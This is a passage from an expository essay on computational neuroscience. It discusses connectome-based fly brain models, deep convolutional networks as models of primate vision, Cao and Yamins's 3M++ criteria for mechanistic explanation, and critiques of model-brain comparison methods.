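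Cao and Yamins accept that the seven-layer network makes adequate predictions but deny that it explains how the cell works. The cell doesn't contain seven subsystems connected in series, the units in a layer don't correspond to molecules or groups of molecules, and the weights have no physical meaning. If we ignored all these differences, we could describe the network and the compartment model the same way, as a single box with inputs and outputs, but that description would be too coarse to run. Cao and Yamins regard the network as a useful form of nonlinear regression, which fits a curve to data.

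The fitted networks did help to show where some of the cell's complexity comes from. Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors, a kind of channel at the cell's inputs, from the compartment model, and a network with a single hidden layer was then enough to imitate it. They used the size of the network needed to imitate the model as a measure of its complexity. But they had to remove the receptors from the compartment model, because the seven-layer network has no units that correspond to receptors.

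If it takes seven layers of artificial units to imitate one neuron, a single unit, which adds up its inputs and applies one simple function, seems a poor substitute for a neuron. On Cao and Yamins's analogy with the chip, however, using such units to model one cell's biophysics is like using logic gates to describe voltages. A model that tracks only how often neurons fire makes less detailed predictions and may be far simpler. Whether very simple neurons are good enough depends on the behaviour being explained, and the fly brain has made it possible to check this for a few behaviours.

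### A whole fly brain with identical neurons

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) based the model in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* on the connectome of an adult fruit fly, a map of its neurons and the synapses between them. The brain has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Earlier simulations were smaller. *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* describes one from 2019 with 20,089 neurons and about a million synapses.

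Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same two equations, known as a leaky integrate-and-fire model:

- dv/dt = (g − (v − Vrest)) / T
- dg/dt = −g / τ

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is its recent input. Each incoming spike raises g by 0.275 mV for every synapse between the two neurons if the sending neuron is excitatory, or lowers it by the same amount if it is inhibitory. g then decays with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds, and the voltage leaks back towards its resting value of −52 mV with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. If v reaches −45 mV, the neuron spikes and v returns to rest.

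Nothing in this model corresponds to m, h or n, because a rule produces the spike that Hodgkin and Huxley derived from currents. According to the model's equations, one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by about 0.04 mV at its peak, so a resting neuron needs roughly 160 excitatory synapses active at once to reach threshold. The 0.275 mV is the only free parameter. Everything else comes from earlier studies of flies, the connectome, or predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, which determine whether the model treats the neuron as excitatory or inhibitory.

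A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the modellers activated the sugar-sensing neurons, MN9 fired in every simulation. When they shuffled the connection weights, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring. They stimulated and silenced the most responsive neurons one at a time and identified 47 that respond to sugar and can make MN9 fire. Of these, 14 are also necessary for MN9 to fire normally.

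To check the model independently, Shiu and colleagues made flies in which light activates a chosen type of neuron. The model predicted that 11 of 106 types would make MN9 fire, and activating 10 of those 11 made flies lift the proboscis. So did activating 4 of the 95 types that it predicted would not. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, though always answering "no" would have been right about 92. Across all 164 predictions that they could test, 91% agreed with experiment, compared with 84% when this screen is excluded.

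Some of the successes are harder to attribute to luck. Researchers had thought that one group of taste neurons, labelled Ir94e, helps attract flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted instead that these neurons would inhibit the proboscis, but not enough to block its response to strong sugar. Both predictions were correct.

Another case concerns the neurons that make a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect directly to a cell called aBN1, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. In the simulation, only the first group strongly activated aBN1, and recordings from flies showed the same, though someone reading the wiring diagram might expect both groups to activate it. The second group also excites three neurons that appear to inhibit aBN1. Silencing those three in the simulation let the second group activate aBN1, though nobody had yet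 tried this in a fly.

Silencing neurons one at a time probably worked better here than Jonas and Kording's lesions did in the chip because Shiu and colleagues chose narrow behaviours with known inputs and outputs, such as one taste and one motor neuron. Jonas and Kording tested whether a video game would start, which is a broader behaviour.

The model's failures show which omitted details mattered. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis but has no effect in the model. Phantom appears to inhibit a neuron called Scapula, which inhibits a neuron that drives MN9. In a real brain, Phantom could allow MN9 to fire by quieting Scapula, but neurons in the model are silent until something excites them, so Scapula has no activity to suppress. Another cell type, Usnea, is necessary for feeding in flies but not in the model. Blocking the processing of neuropeptides (signalling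 molecules that the model leaves out) in Usnea had the same effect on flies as silencing it.

Shiu and colleagues also omitted the shapes of the neurons, the direct electrical connections between them, and internal states such as hunger, and they don't expect the model's absolute firing rates to be accurate. The model could predict which neurons drive feeding and grooming without most of these details, but running it revealed two omitted details that it needed.

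### Filling in the unknowns by training

Modelling all neurons as identical is a bad starting point for explaining behaviours that depend on timing. To detect motion, for example, a circuit has to compare what each part of the eye sees now with what a neighbouring part saw a moment ago, so some signals have to be slower than others. A connectome doesn't record how fast each neuron responds.

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, filled in the missing values by training. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections, taken from the wiring of the fly's visual system. Neurons of the same type share a response speed and resting voltage, and connections between the same two types share a strength per synapse. This leaves 734 unknown values, compared with more than a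 million for a network without the connectome. The researchers trained these values on video clips, not on recordings from a fly, until the network, with a small decoder reading its activity, could estimate motion in the clips.

The researchers trained 50 versions of the model, which turned out differently, and compared the activity of the ten that did best at the task with the findings of 26 earlier studies. Some visual neurons respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. The typical prediction of the ten was correct for all 32 cell types whose preference was known from experiments, and the single best version was correct for 30. The models also predicted that the T4 and T5 cells detect the direction of motion and that the neurons that give them input do not. One of the errors was in a cell type called Tm4, whose predicted response to light went in the wrong direction.

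The researchers then removed information from the model to see what the predictions depended on:

| What the modellers supplied | Bright or dim preference | Direction of motion |
|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, with training | Correct | Correct |
| Full wiring, with random values for the unknowns | Correct | Poor |
| Individual connections and their signs but not synapse counts, with training | Correct | Which cells are selective, but not for which direction |
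| Only which cell types connect, with training | Poor | Poor |

The perfect score on brightness is therefore little evidence that training helped, because the wiring produces that score even with random values. A good score on motion requires both the wiring and the trained values. The number of cell types also mattered. Merging the four T4 subtypes into one type, and the four T5 subtypes into another, did not reduce performance, but sorting all neurons into excitatory, inhibitory and mixed types reduced it to the level of random values.

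The trained model also provides a short explanation of how a T4 cell works. The cell receives fast excitation from one place in the visual field and delayed inhibition from a place next to it. A bright edge moving in the preferred direction reaches the excitatory place first, so the cell responds before the inhibition arrives. An edge moving the opposite way reaches the inhibitory place first, and the delay makes the two signals coincide and largely cancel. A person can use this explanation to predict, without simulating 45,669 neurons, that removing the delay would make the cell less selective for direction.

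### What the wiring leaves open

The small network from the first section shows why a wiring diagram may not be enough. Suppose we know all its connections and weights but not its thresholds. If the threshold of h2 is 1.5, the output is 1 when exactly one input is on. If the threshold is 2.5, h2 never comes on, and the output is 1 when at least one input is on. The wiring is identical in both cases, but we could distinguish them by recording h2 once with both inputs on.

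Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem with pairs of artificial networks. A "teacher" stood in for the brain, and a "student" had the same wiring but not the teacher's settings for individual neurons. The fuller account, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, reports that the wiring is often not enough to determine the activity, even in a network that performs a specific task. But when the student was also trained to match recordings from a few of the teacher's neurons, it predicted the others well above chance. The number of recordings needed depended on the number of independent patterns in the activity, not the number of neurons. This method failed when the student lacked the teacher's wiring. Two of the test cases used fly connectomes, one from the circuits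 that control movement in larvae and one from the circuits behind the adult's sense of direction.

The visual system model has the same ambiguity. The T4c cell, which detects upward motion in real flies, preferred upward motion in some of the 50 trained versions, downward motion in others, and had no preference in the rest. The average errors on the task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively, so the correct versions did only slightly better. The upward and downward versions also differed in which of two neighbouring cell types responds to light getting brighter and which to light getting dimmer. Measuring T4c alone is therefore enough to determine how the other two respond.

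Lappalainen and colleagues think sparse wiring helps because each missing connection leaves one fewer strength to estimate. They tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. When 10% of the possible connections existed, a network trained with the correct wiring but unknown strengths matched the original network's activity with a median correlation of 0.85. With 80% of the connections, the correlation fell to 0.38. Adding even noisy estimates of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density.

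A smaller brain is not necessarily easier to model. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and its wiring diagram was published nearly 40 years ago, according to Kyllmann and Keesey's review *Connectomes* (September 2026). Yet Shiu and colleagues cite recent work in which this wiring alone was a poor predictor of how activity spreads through the worm. They attribute this to signals that travel outside synapses, which their own model also leaves out. Some worm modellers have responded by using the anatomy as a constraint and fitting the rest of the model to recordings, according to *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*. The comparison with the fly is uneven because most of the fly predictions concerned which cells take part in a few well-studied behaviours, and such predictions can be right even when the details of the activity are wrong.

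Researchers can sometimes predict function from the wiring without simulating a brain. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) predicted from the connections alone that six cell types in the fly's visual system belong to a circuit for seeing shapes and respond to the orientation of what the fly sees. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings from living flies have since confirmed the predicted function of three of these types, called Dm3. But they describe connectomes as necessary, not sufficient, because synapse counts don't translate directly into connection strength and a static map doesn't show how connections change.

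In mammals, researchers are still working out which biological details a model needs. Zhang, Zhang and Mihalas, in *Predicting Neural Activity from Connectome Embedding Spaces*, argue that only a small part of the information in a mouse's cortical wiring appears relevant to its activity, because that activity follows far fewer independent patterns than the wiring could support. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* (2025) compared standard networks with ones that have spiking neurons and separate excitatory and inhibitory cells. Only some of these additions improved predictions of what happens when experimenters use light to disturb neurons in living mice.

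## Deep networks as models of the primate visual system

Whereas the fly models started from a wiring diagram, many current models of how monkeys and people recognise objects start from the task. Modellers build an artificial network with several stages, train it to name the objects in photographs, and only then compare its activations with recordings from the brain. The network has no spikes, ion channels or neuropeptides. Cao and Yamins developed 3M++ to decide whether a network like this can still be a mechanistic explanation, and they argue that in some cases it can.

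### From edges to objects

The ventral visual pathway is a series of areas in the cortex that turns signals from the eye into a form an animal can use to recognise objects. The signals reach V1 first, then pass through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Neurons in V1 respond to edges at particular orientations. In IT, weighted sums of firing rates are enough to determine the category, position and size of the object the animal is looking at.

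Each area contains a map of the visual field, and its neurons respond in much the same ways at every position on the map. Modellers describe this with convolution, which applies one set of weights, called a filter, to every small patch of an image. Suppose four pixels in a row have brightness 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the filter subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. The result is 0, 1, 0, and the 1 marks the edge. Striped filters at different orientations, called Gabor filters, predict the responses of V1 neurons fairly well when followed by a simple nonlinear step. Cao and Yamins say this model meets 3M++, because it runs on any image and one of its units can stand for one neuron.

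Until about 2010, nobody had found a formula that worked as well for V4 or IT. A deep convolutional network doesn't need one, because training sets its filters. Each layer filters its input, applies a threshold, pools neighbouring results and rescales them, and the next layer does the same with the output.

### How coarse a model can be

3M++ adds two criteria to Kaplan and Craver's 3M. One requires a model to be runnable without needless detail. Cao and Yamins call such a model a "predictively adequate runnable abstraction".

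How much detail a model needs depends on the behaviour it has to account for. A model that only has to match a monkey's average accuracy can be coarser than one that has to predict which photographs the monkey will get wrong. Cao and Yamins think that even matching average accuracy rules out models with one variable per brain area, which are common in studies of how areas connect. A model needs many units in each area because a single number for the whole of V4 can't represent which shapes are where, and without that information the model is very unlikely to recognise anything from pixels.

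### Treating the model as another animal

The other criterion, transform similarity, concerns how to match the model's parts to the brain's. A neuron in one monkey's IT usually has no exact counterpart in another's. Neuroscientists still treat IT as the same area in both animals, so they must already accept some way of translating between the two brains. Cao and Yamins propose that modellers use the same kind of translation between a model and an animal.

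For higher visual areas, researchers often assume that the translation is linear. Let t(x) be the firing rate of one neuron in the target animal when it sees image x, and let s1(x) to sM(x) be the rates of M neurons in the same area of another animal. The assumption is that constants a1 to aM exist such that, for every image,

t(x) = a1 s1(x) + a2 s2(x) + … + aM sM(x)

To compare a model with the brain, modellers replace s1 to sM with the activations of units in one layer and look for constants that make the two sides approximately equal. Cao and Yamins call the weighted sum a "synthetic neuron". They defend it against the possible objection that a mixture of many units is not a part of any mechanism. They argue that researchers need the same formula to say that two monkeys have the same area, so researchers can't expect a model of the species to match more directly.

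Under this criterion, two animals can count as similar even if no neuron in one matches a neuron in the other. Suppose one animal has two neurons that behave like h1 and h2 in the small network from the first section, and another has a neuron p that fires at the rate h1 + h2 and a neuron q that fires at h1 − h2. The animals count as similar because p and q are weighted sums of h1 and h2, and h1 and h2 are weighted sums of p and q, with h1 = (p + q)/2 and h2 = (p − q)/2.

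The rival network, with g1 and g2, gives the same output on every input, but it doesn't count as similar under transform similarity because its mechanism is different. When exactly one input is on, h1 and h2 have the same activations whichever input it is, while the activations of g1 and g2 depend on which input is on, so no function of h1 and h2 can reproduce g1.

Cao and Yamins give several reasons for choosing linear maps. Each area transforms its input nonlinearly, so a linear map can't turn V4's responses into IT's, and the criterion therefore distinguishes the two areas. If two animals' responses match under an invertible linear map, a linear readout will perform equally well on both. Existing data also supported the choice, since linear maps matched responses from the same area in two animals much more closely than responses from V4 and IT in one animal.

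They present the choice of linear maps as provisional, because at the time nobody had recorded enough neurons to establish it. A stricter neuron-to-neuron match may be possible in the retina. Linear maps seem slightly too loose even for IT, which has clusters of neurons that prefer faces. A linear map can change the proportion of these neurons, but real brains don't differ from each other in that way.

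### What the mapping rules out

The universal approximation theorem implies, roughly, that a network with a single hidden layer can imitate any deep network if the layer is large enough, though it may need exponentially more units than the deep network. Such a network could pass the test of running on new images, but Cao and Yamins say it fails transform similarity, because the map from one enormous layer to several smaller stages is nothing like the map between two monkeys' visual systems.

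Whether it fails depends on which direction modellers test. With enough hidden units, a network of this kind could approximate any neuron's response to an image as a weighted sum of those units, which is all the equation above requires. The difficulty is in the other direction, where the neurons of one area would have to reproduce the activation of every unit in the enormous layer. Cao and Yamins describe similarity transforms as invertible, so their conclusion holds if modellers test both directions, but most studies have mapped only from the model to the brain.

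The protein-folding networks fail 3M++ for the same reason as the deep network fitted to one neuron. They match their targets only when each is described as a single box, and that description isn't runnable.

### Two kinds of translation

Cao and Yamins summarise 3M++ in a diagram. The brain, in all its biological detail, is on one side, and the model, as it physically runs on a graphics chip, is on the other. An abstract description between them includes only activations or firing rates.

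Coarse-grainings map the chip and the brain to the same abstract description. They discard information and can't be reversed, and they discard different details, such as transistors in the chip and ion channels in the brain. Similarity transforms link one animal to another, and the model to each animal, within the abstract description. They are largely reversible and should be of the same type in every case.

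The diagram also includes time. Suppose we know the brain's abstract state at one moment and want the model's state at the next. We can wait for the brain to change and then translate its new state into the model's terms, or we can translate first and run the model forward. If both routes give the same answer, the diagram commutes, and Cao and Yamins count the model as predictively adequate. A simple decoder must also be able to read the behaviour off the abstract state.

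The abstract level must be coarse enough for a chip and a brain to have states in common, but fine enough to produce the behaviour. Researchers can't check directly whether a brain has such a level, because they can't observe all of its low-level activity. In Cao and Yamins's view, a model that meets the criteria proves by example that the brain has one.

Nothing in the diagram is an algorithm in Marr's sense. Cao and Yamins consider this appropriate, since they think a biological system may produce its behaviour without using variables that have a clear psychological meaning. They first say that a concise algorithmic description may not exist, and then that we cannot expect one. Their argument supports only the first, weaker claim. The trained model of the fly's visual system was also large, yet it yielded a short account of how T4 cells detect motion. Object recognition may not have such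 an account, but finding out would require looking for one.

### How well the networks predict neurons

The best-known evidence comes from a 2014 study by Yamins and colleagues. In studies of this kind, modellers train a convolutional network to categorise objects, without using any brain data. They show the same images to the network and to monkeys, and use some of the images to fit a linear map from the network's activations to the responses of the monkeys' neurons. Then they test how well the map predicts the neurons' responses to the remaining images.

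The study's network accounted for about 50% of the image-to-image variance in IT responses, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 between predicted and actual responses. The network's last layer predicted IT best, and an intermediate layer predicted V4 best. Other studies have found that early layers resemble early visual areas, and that training produces filters like the Gabor filters of V1 without anyone building them in. Cao and Yamins consider these matches important because training rewarded only the final answer, yet it also shaped the intermediate stages.

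The 2014 study also tested "ideal observers", models that receive the correct category of each object, or all of its recorded attributes, from the experimenters. They do the task perfectly but predict IT less well than the network does. They can't run on pixels, and Cao and Yamins infer that having to run is an important constraint on a model of the brain. This is plausible, but the two kinds of model also differ in other ways. A list of attributes leaves out many properties of an image that IT might respond to, whereas a network layer contains many varied responses. Running on pixels was also not enough by itself, since several older models in the comparison did so and predicted IT less well than the trained network.

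No model could reach 100% in such a test, because neurons respond slightly differently each time an animal sees the same image, and animals differ from one another. Researchers call the best achievable score the noise ceiling. Cao and Yamins define it by how well one animal predicts another, since they think a model of a species need not predict an animal better than another member of the species can.

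However, their calculation contains a mistake. They take a correlation of 0.7 for the network and about 0.8 between animals, and conclude that the network's normalised correlation is about 0.93 and that it explains about 87% of the variance. Dividing 0.7 by 0.8 gives 0.875, and squaring that gives about 0.77, so the network would explain about 77% of what another monkey would. The printed figures would make sense if 0.875 were already a share of variance, because its square root is 0.935, but the paper describes both inputs as correlations. The 77% also depends on the 0.8, which comes from a personal communication that readers can't check.

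Cao and Yamins take the unexplained remainder seriously. They say that a model would ultimately have to be statistically indistinguishable from another animal, and that this will probably require feedback connections, which the networks lack. But they also think the networks are good evidence that fast categorisation can mostly be explained without feedback or individual spikes.

### Measuring the mapping between animals

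When Cao and Yamins proposed transform similarity, they had to assume that the right maps were linear. Both later worked on an attempt to find the right maps. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) defines the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between subjects as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it contains only some of the other's functions. For example, pairing neurons one to one is stricter than allowing any linear map, because every such pairing is also a linear map.

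They judged each candidate on how well it predicted one subject from another and on its specificity, meaning how well it told areas apart. To measure specificity, they used the score

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average dissimilarity between a subject's responses in one area and other subjects' responses in the same area, and b is the average dissimilarity to responses in other areas. To take some invented numbers, if a is 0.2 and b is 0.8, the score is 0.75. A very strict mapping might find little in common even between matching areas, so that a is 0.7 and b is 0.9, and the score drops to 0.22. A very flexible one might make everything look alike, with a at 0.1 and b at 0.2, for a score of 0.5.

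Thobani and colleagues began with simulated subjects, which were copies of one network trained from different random starting points. They recorded each copy's activations for 10,000 images. Linear maps predicted one copy from another only moderately well in the middle layers, which was surprising because the copies differed only in their random start and the order of their training images. The cause was the activation function, the nonlinear step at the end of each unit's calculation. Before that step, the copies were close to linearly related in every layer. The step made the relationship less linear, and the sums in the next layer made it close to linear again. Thobani and colleagues call this alternation "zippering".

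For example, suppose one subject has two units whose sums are u and v, another has a unit whose sum is u − v, and the nonlinear step replaces negative numbers with 0. When u and v are 3 and 1, the second subject's unit outputs 2. When they are 1 and 3, it outputs 0. The linear map that fits both cases is 0.75u − 0.25v. But when u and v are both 2, this map predicts 1, while the unit outputs 0. The exact linear relation between the sums therefore does not hold between the outputs of the nonlinear step.

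Thobani and colleagues therefore tried a "zippering transform", which undoes the activation function, applies a linear map and then reapplies the function. This was possible because their networks used a smooth function that can always be undone. The transform predicted much better than a linear map alone. A seven-layer network trained on a million images, which is a far more flexible mapping, did not do substantially better, so the zippering transform was probably near the limit of prediction accuracy. The transform also had higher specificity than the seven-layer network, which made the layers harder to tell apart. Soft matching, a stricter method that pairs up individual units, was worse than a linear map at both prediction and specificity.

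In 31 mice that had viewed 118 visual stimuli, soft matching again predicted worst. Linear maps did substantially better, and an approximate version of the zippering transform did better still. In people, linear maps predicted best, and zippering did almost as well. The human data came from functional MRI, which measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue, and Thobani and colleagues suggest that these measurements are too coarse to reveal the effect of a single neuron's activation function.

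These results weaken the common assumption that researchers must choose between predicting well and identifying the right mechanism. The strictest mapping was poor at both, because a method that can't match the same area across two subjects can't reliably distinguish it from other areas. But the evidence is strongest for the simulated subjects, and Thobani and colleagues acknowledge that differences between random starting points may not resemble the differences between real animals. The mouse experiment used few stimuli and sampled a limited number of neurons.

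The study also supports testing models in both directions, since the brains of two animals can each be mapped to the other. It compared human visual areas with several networks, including a topographic network, whose training also constrains how its units are laid out in space. Linear maps from the networks to the brain barely distinguished the networks, but maps from the brain to the networks clearly favoured the topographic one. A model may contain everything needed to predict a brain along with many activations that have no counterpart there, and only mapping from brain to model reveals these extra activations.

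### Does prediction show a shared mechanism?

Critics doubt that a good match between activations shows that a network and a brain work the same way. Grujičić makes this case against representational similarity analysis, the main alternative to linear mapping, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*. Researchers using this analysis measure how differently a brain area responds to the two images in each pair, do the same for a network layer, and compare the two tables of differences.

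Researchers first have to choose a measure of difference between responses. Suppose three recording sites respond to an orange with activity 1, 2 and 3, and to a pear with 2, 4 and 6. Correlation treats these responses as identical because they have the same pattern. Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points, treats them as different because the second is twice as strong. The choice of measure therefore amounts to an assumption about whether later areas use the overall strength of a response. Grujičić describes how this choice affected the conclusion of a 2014 study of an area that responds to faces. With correlation, the results favoured the hypothesis that each neuron prefers a single view of a face. With Euclidean distance, they couldn't distinguish this hypothesis from the one that neurons respond alike to mirror-image views.

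Grujičić concludes that the networks are not how-actually explanations, because researchers pick a measure without establishing which one reflects what the brain uses to recognise objects. Grujičić argues that they aren't even how-possibly explanations, because a how-possibly model should narrow down the possible mechanisms and these networks include too little biology to do that. For example, networks in use have had anywhere from 8 to 200 layers.

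3M++ partly settles the choice of measure by requiring one that relates the brains of different animals. Thobani and colleagues followed this rule, and in their simulated subjects the zippering transform distinguished layers better than representational similarity analysis did. But a measure can identify an area very well without picking out the properties that later areas use. To establish which properties those are, Grujičić recommends checking whether networks that score as similar on a measure also make similar errors, and regards altering the neural activity as the best test.

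Grujičić and Illari's *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics* raises the same worry about linear maps. When modellers combine many units into a synthetic neuron, they may be using information that the network contains but doesn't use to recognise objects. The paper examines two studies that went beyond passive comparison.

In 2019, Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design artificial images for particular recording sites in monkeys' V4. Some images were meant to activate a site more strongly than any natural image had, and others to activate one site while keeping the others' activity low. Many of these images looked nothing like photographs, but they still changed the sites' activity as intended. This is a demanding test of whether a model works on new inputs.

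Sexton and Love's 2022 study is less favourable. They translated recorded brain activity into activations for a network layer and let the network continue from there. If early brain areas correspond to early layers, activity from an early area should work best in an early layer. But the network categorised well only when they put this activity into a late layer. Grujičić and Illari conclude that these studies make progress in predicting and controlling the brain but not yet in explaining it, because their results conflict on which part of the network corresponds to which part of the brain.

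In a much-discussed 2023 critique, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues question judging networks by how well they predict brain data. People recognise objects mainly by shape, while networks often rely on texture. Shape and texture usually go together in photographs. If every cat in a set of images has both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, a unit that detects fur will perfectly predict a neuron that detects the outline. Only an unusual image, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, would distinguish the unit from the neuron. Similarly, the theory "OR" in the first section matched the small network on three inputs and failed on the fourth. Bowers and colleagues recommend using psychological experiments to decide between models.

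In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues (including Craver, who proposed 3M with Kaplan) accept that a bias towards texture counts against a network as an explanation of how people categorise, but they don't think it counts against deep networks in general, or against the same network as an explanation of something else. They consider the question in their title badly posed, because every model has features that its makers never meant to attribute to the brain. Nobody claims that V4 has as many neurons as a network layer has units, and many modellers don't claim that the brain learns the way the network does. Modellers do often claim that successive layers correspond to successive visual areas, and Colaço and colleagues think Sexton and Love's result is a proper objection to that claim.

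This reply makes the dispute more manageable, but it requires a modeller to say in advance which features should match. For example, Cao and Yamins cite a 2018 study by Rajalingham and colleagues as evidence that the errors of trained networks largely, though not completely, agree with those of people and monkeys. Colaço and colleagues cite the same study as a source for the claim that networks fail to capture how people categorise. A partial match in behaviour can support either claim, depending on how finely one describes the behaviour.

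Even if a network matches the brain in every way its makers claim, it may not help anyone understand vision, because its weights are as hard to interpret as the microprocessor's netlist. Colaço and colleagues add that people can fail to understand the mapping too, not just the model. They find it "far from obvious" how a weighted sum of activations amounts to an equivalence between operations in a network and activities in the brain. Cao and Yamins discuss intelligibility in a second paper.

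### A Turing test for brain models

Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, use the comparison between individuals to set the standard a model must meet. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's. The NeuroAI version also requires the machine's internal activity to be indistinguishable from a brain's, allowing for the differences between individual brains.

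The procedure uses a measure of distance between two sets of responses. Researchers calculate this distance between every pair of animals, and between the model and every animal. The model passes if a statistical test shows no significant difference between the two groups of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger on some summary, such as the average.

With few animals, the statistical part is easy to pass. Three animals give three distances between animals and three between the model and an animal. Even if the three model distances are the largest, this is one of 20 equally likely arrangements, so a rank-based test gives a p-value no lower than 0.05. Under the definition, a model fails at the usual 5% level only if the p-value is below 0.05, so no model could fail this part, and only the comparison of averages could rule a model out.

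The test also makes the ceiling explicit. Many studies base the ceiling on repeated recordings from the same animal, but Feather and colleagues point out that the similarity between two animals is typically lower. Models therefore come closer to the ceiling when it is based on similarity between animals. They reach about 90% of that ceiling on common data sets from monkey IT and nearly 90% in the visual cortex of mice, but fall far short in a frontal area of the monkey brain.

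Feather and colleagues take the high scores as a reason to look for harder data sets, because models still behave differently from people. In a 2024 paper, Malhotra and Bowers claim that networks predict IT largely because both respond to the background of an image. Feather and colleagues reply that IT does contain information about properties other than an object's category, so a model that captures the background captures a real part of what IT represents.

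They leave the choice of distance measure to the researcher, so a model can pass one version of the test and fail another. They recommend the strictest suitable mapping and cite Thobani and colleagues, but every choice again raises Grujičić's question about which properties matter for recognition. They also say that comparing internal activity tests a model at Marr's algorithmic level. Cao and Yamins would describe the same comparison as a test of implementation at an abstract level, so researchers can agree on how to compare models with brains without agreeing on how Marr's levels apply.

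### Language models and human language

Language models are a harder case for 3M++. In *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) apply both criteria to language models and conclude that it is too early to say that these models meet either one.

The models run and do well on tests of grammar, but they are less good at predicting how people process language. Researchers often use surprisal, a measure of how improbable a word is according to the model, to predict how long people take to read that word. In sentences that mislead readers about their structure, surprisal underestimates how much difficulty people have. As models of language learning, they also receive unrealistic input. Children hear fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13, and most language models train on at least thousands of times as much text. Some researchers have trained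 models on 100 million words or fewer with good results, but many of the best of these models went through the same text hundreds or thousands of times.

Evidence for transform similarity is also weaker for language than for vision. A 2021 study found that language models predicted a substantial part of the brain's response to sentences, and that even untrained models had some success. A 2024 reanalysis of the data by other researchers found that simple variables such as sentence length and word position could account for much of this predictive success. In the visual studies, by contrast, the trained networks clearly outperformed the simpler models used for comparison.

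Suzuki and Sugawara still think language models are useful as how-possibly explanations. If a model learns a grammatical pattern without any built-in rules of grammar, that is evidence against the claim that learning it requires such rules. They don't think this shows that children learn the pattern the same way.

They also argue that there is no established standard for a successful mapping to the brain, because neuroscientists don't agree on the stages of language processing as they do on the visual areas V1, V4 and IT. This makes it hard to say which model layer should match which brain area. But the standard in 3M++ is how well one person's responses predict another's, which doesn't depend on knowing the stages. Thobani and colleagues think that, with enough data, researchers could estimate the mapping between individuals without knowing the brain's areas in advance, and might discover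 those areas in the process.

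## The training recipe as the explanation

The people who built the visual networks in the last section chose the layers, photographs and training procedure, but not the filters. Some researchers think these choices explain a trained network better than its weights do.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of such a recipe:

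- the architecture, meaning the arrangement of units and connections;
- the data;
- the task, expressed as a number called the loss, which is high when the network does badly on the data;
- the learning rule, including how to set the starting weights.

The usual learning rule is gradient descent. At each step, the computer works out how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases, and then changes the weight by

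new weight = old weight − η × slope

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The starting weights are random. The computer generates them, and the order of the training examples, from a number called the seed.

### A hundred lines of code

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Students can learn what the code does in a course, but they say nobody can explain how the trained network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights. As with the netlist in the microprocessor study, which Kording had co-written earlier, having a full description of the trained network does not explain how it works.

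They argue that this will be hard to change, because understanding requires a compact description and some systems may not have one. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules make a player unbeatable. Nobody has found such rules for Go. By their estimate, there are about 10^1600 reasonably probable games of Go, and a rule that eliminated half of them would still leave 5 × 10^1599. As of 2019, researchers could not readily compress photo-classifying networks below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and a person couldn't read the compressed versions either.

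Lillicrap and Kording think a trained network is hard to explain because the world it learns about is complicated. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that performs as well as people do has to store a great many of them. Lillicrap and Kording therefore reject the analogy with a gas, which physicists can describe by its temperature and pressure without tracking each atom. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, but each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The learning procedure can be described briefly, so they recommend that neuroscientists study how the brain learns to work.

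Blake Richards, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues developed this into a programme for neuroscience in *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019). They proposed describing brain circuits by their architectures, learning rules and objective functions (what the learning improves). The designers of an artificial network specify all three, but neuroscientists would have to infer the brain's from experiments.

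The argument from compressibility assumes that a description has to include everything the network has learned, which seems too strong. Nobody can compress a telephone directory into a few principles, but anyone can learn to look up a number in it. A trained network might similarly store a huge number of facts in a format people can understand. Lillicrap and Kording don't rule this out, and they say that understanding such a network may eventually be possible.

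The recipe is also less compact than the code, because it includes the data. They acknowledge that nobody could take in a whole set of training images. A person can also understand the code without knowing what it will produce. Simon and colleagues report that engineers still find training methods largely by trial and error, which would be unnecessary if engineers could predict the results from the code.

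### Explaining a network by its constraints

Cao and Yamins give the recipe a different role in *Explanatory models in neuroscience, Part 2* (2024; preprint 2021), which is about what makes a model intelligible. They hold that people understand a system when they understand how its behaviour depends on the factors responsible for it, including not only its parts but also the task that shaped it and the resources available for solving that task.

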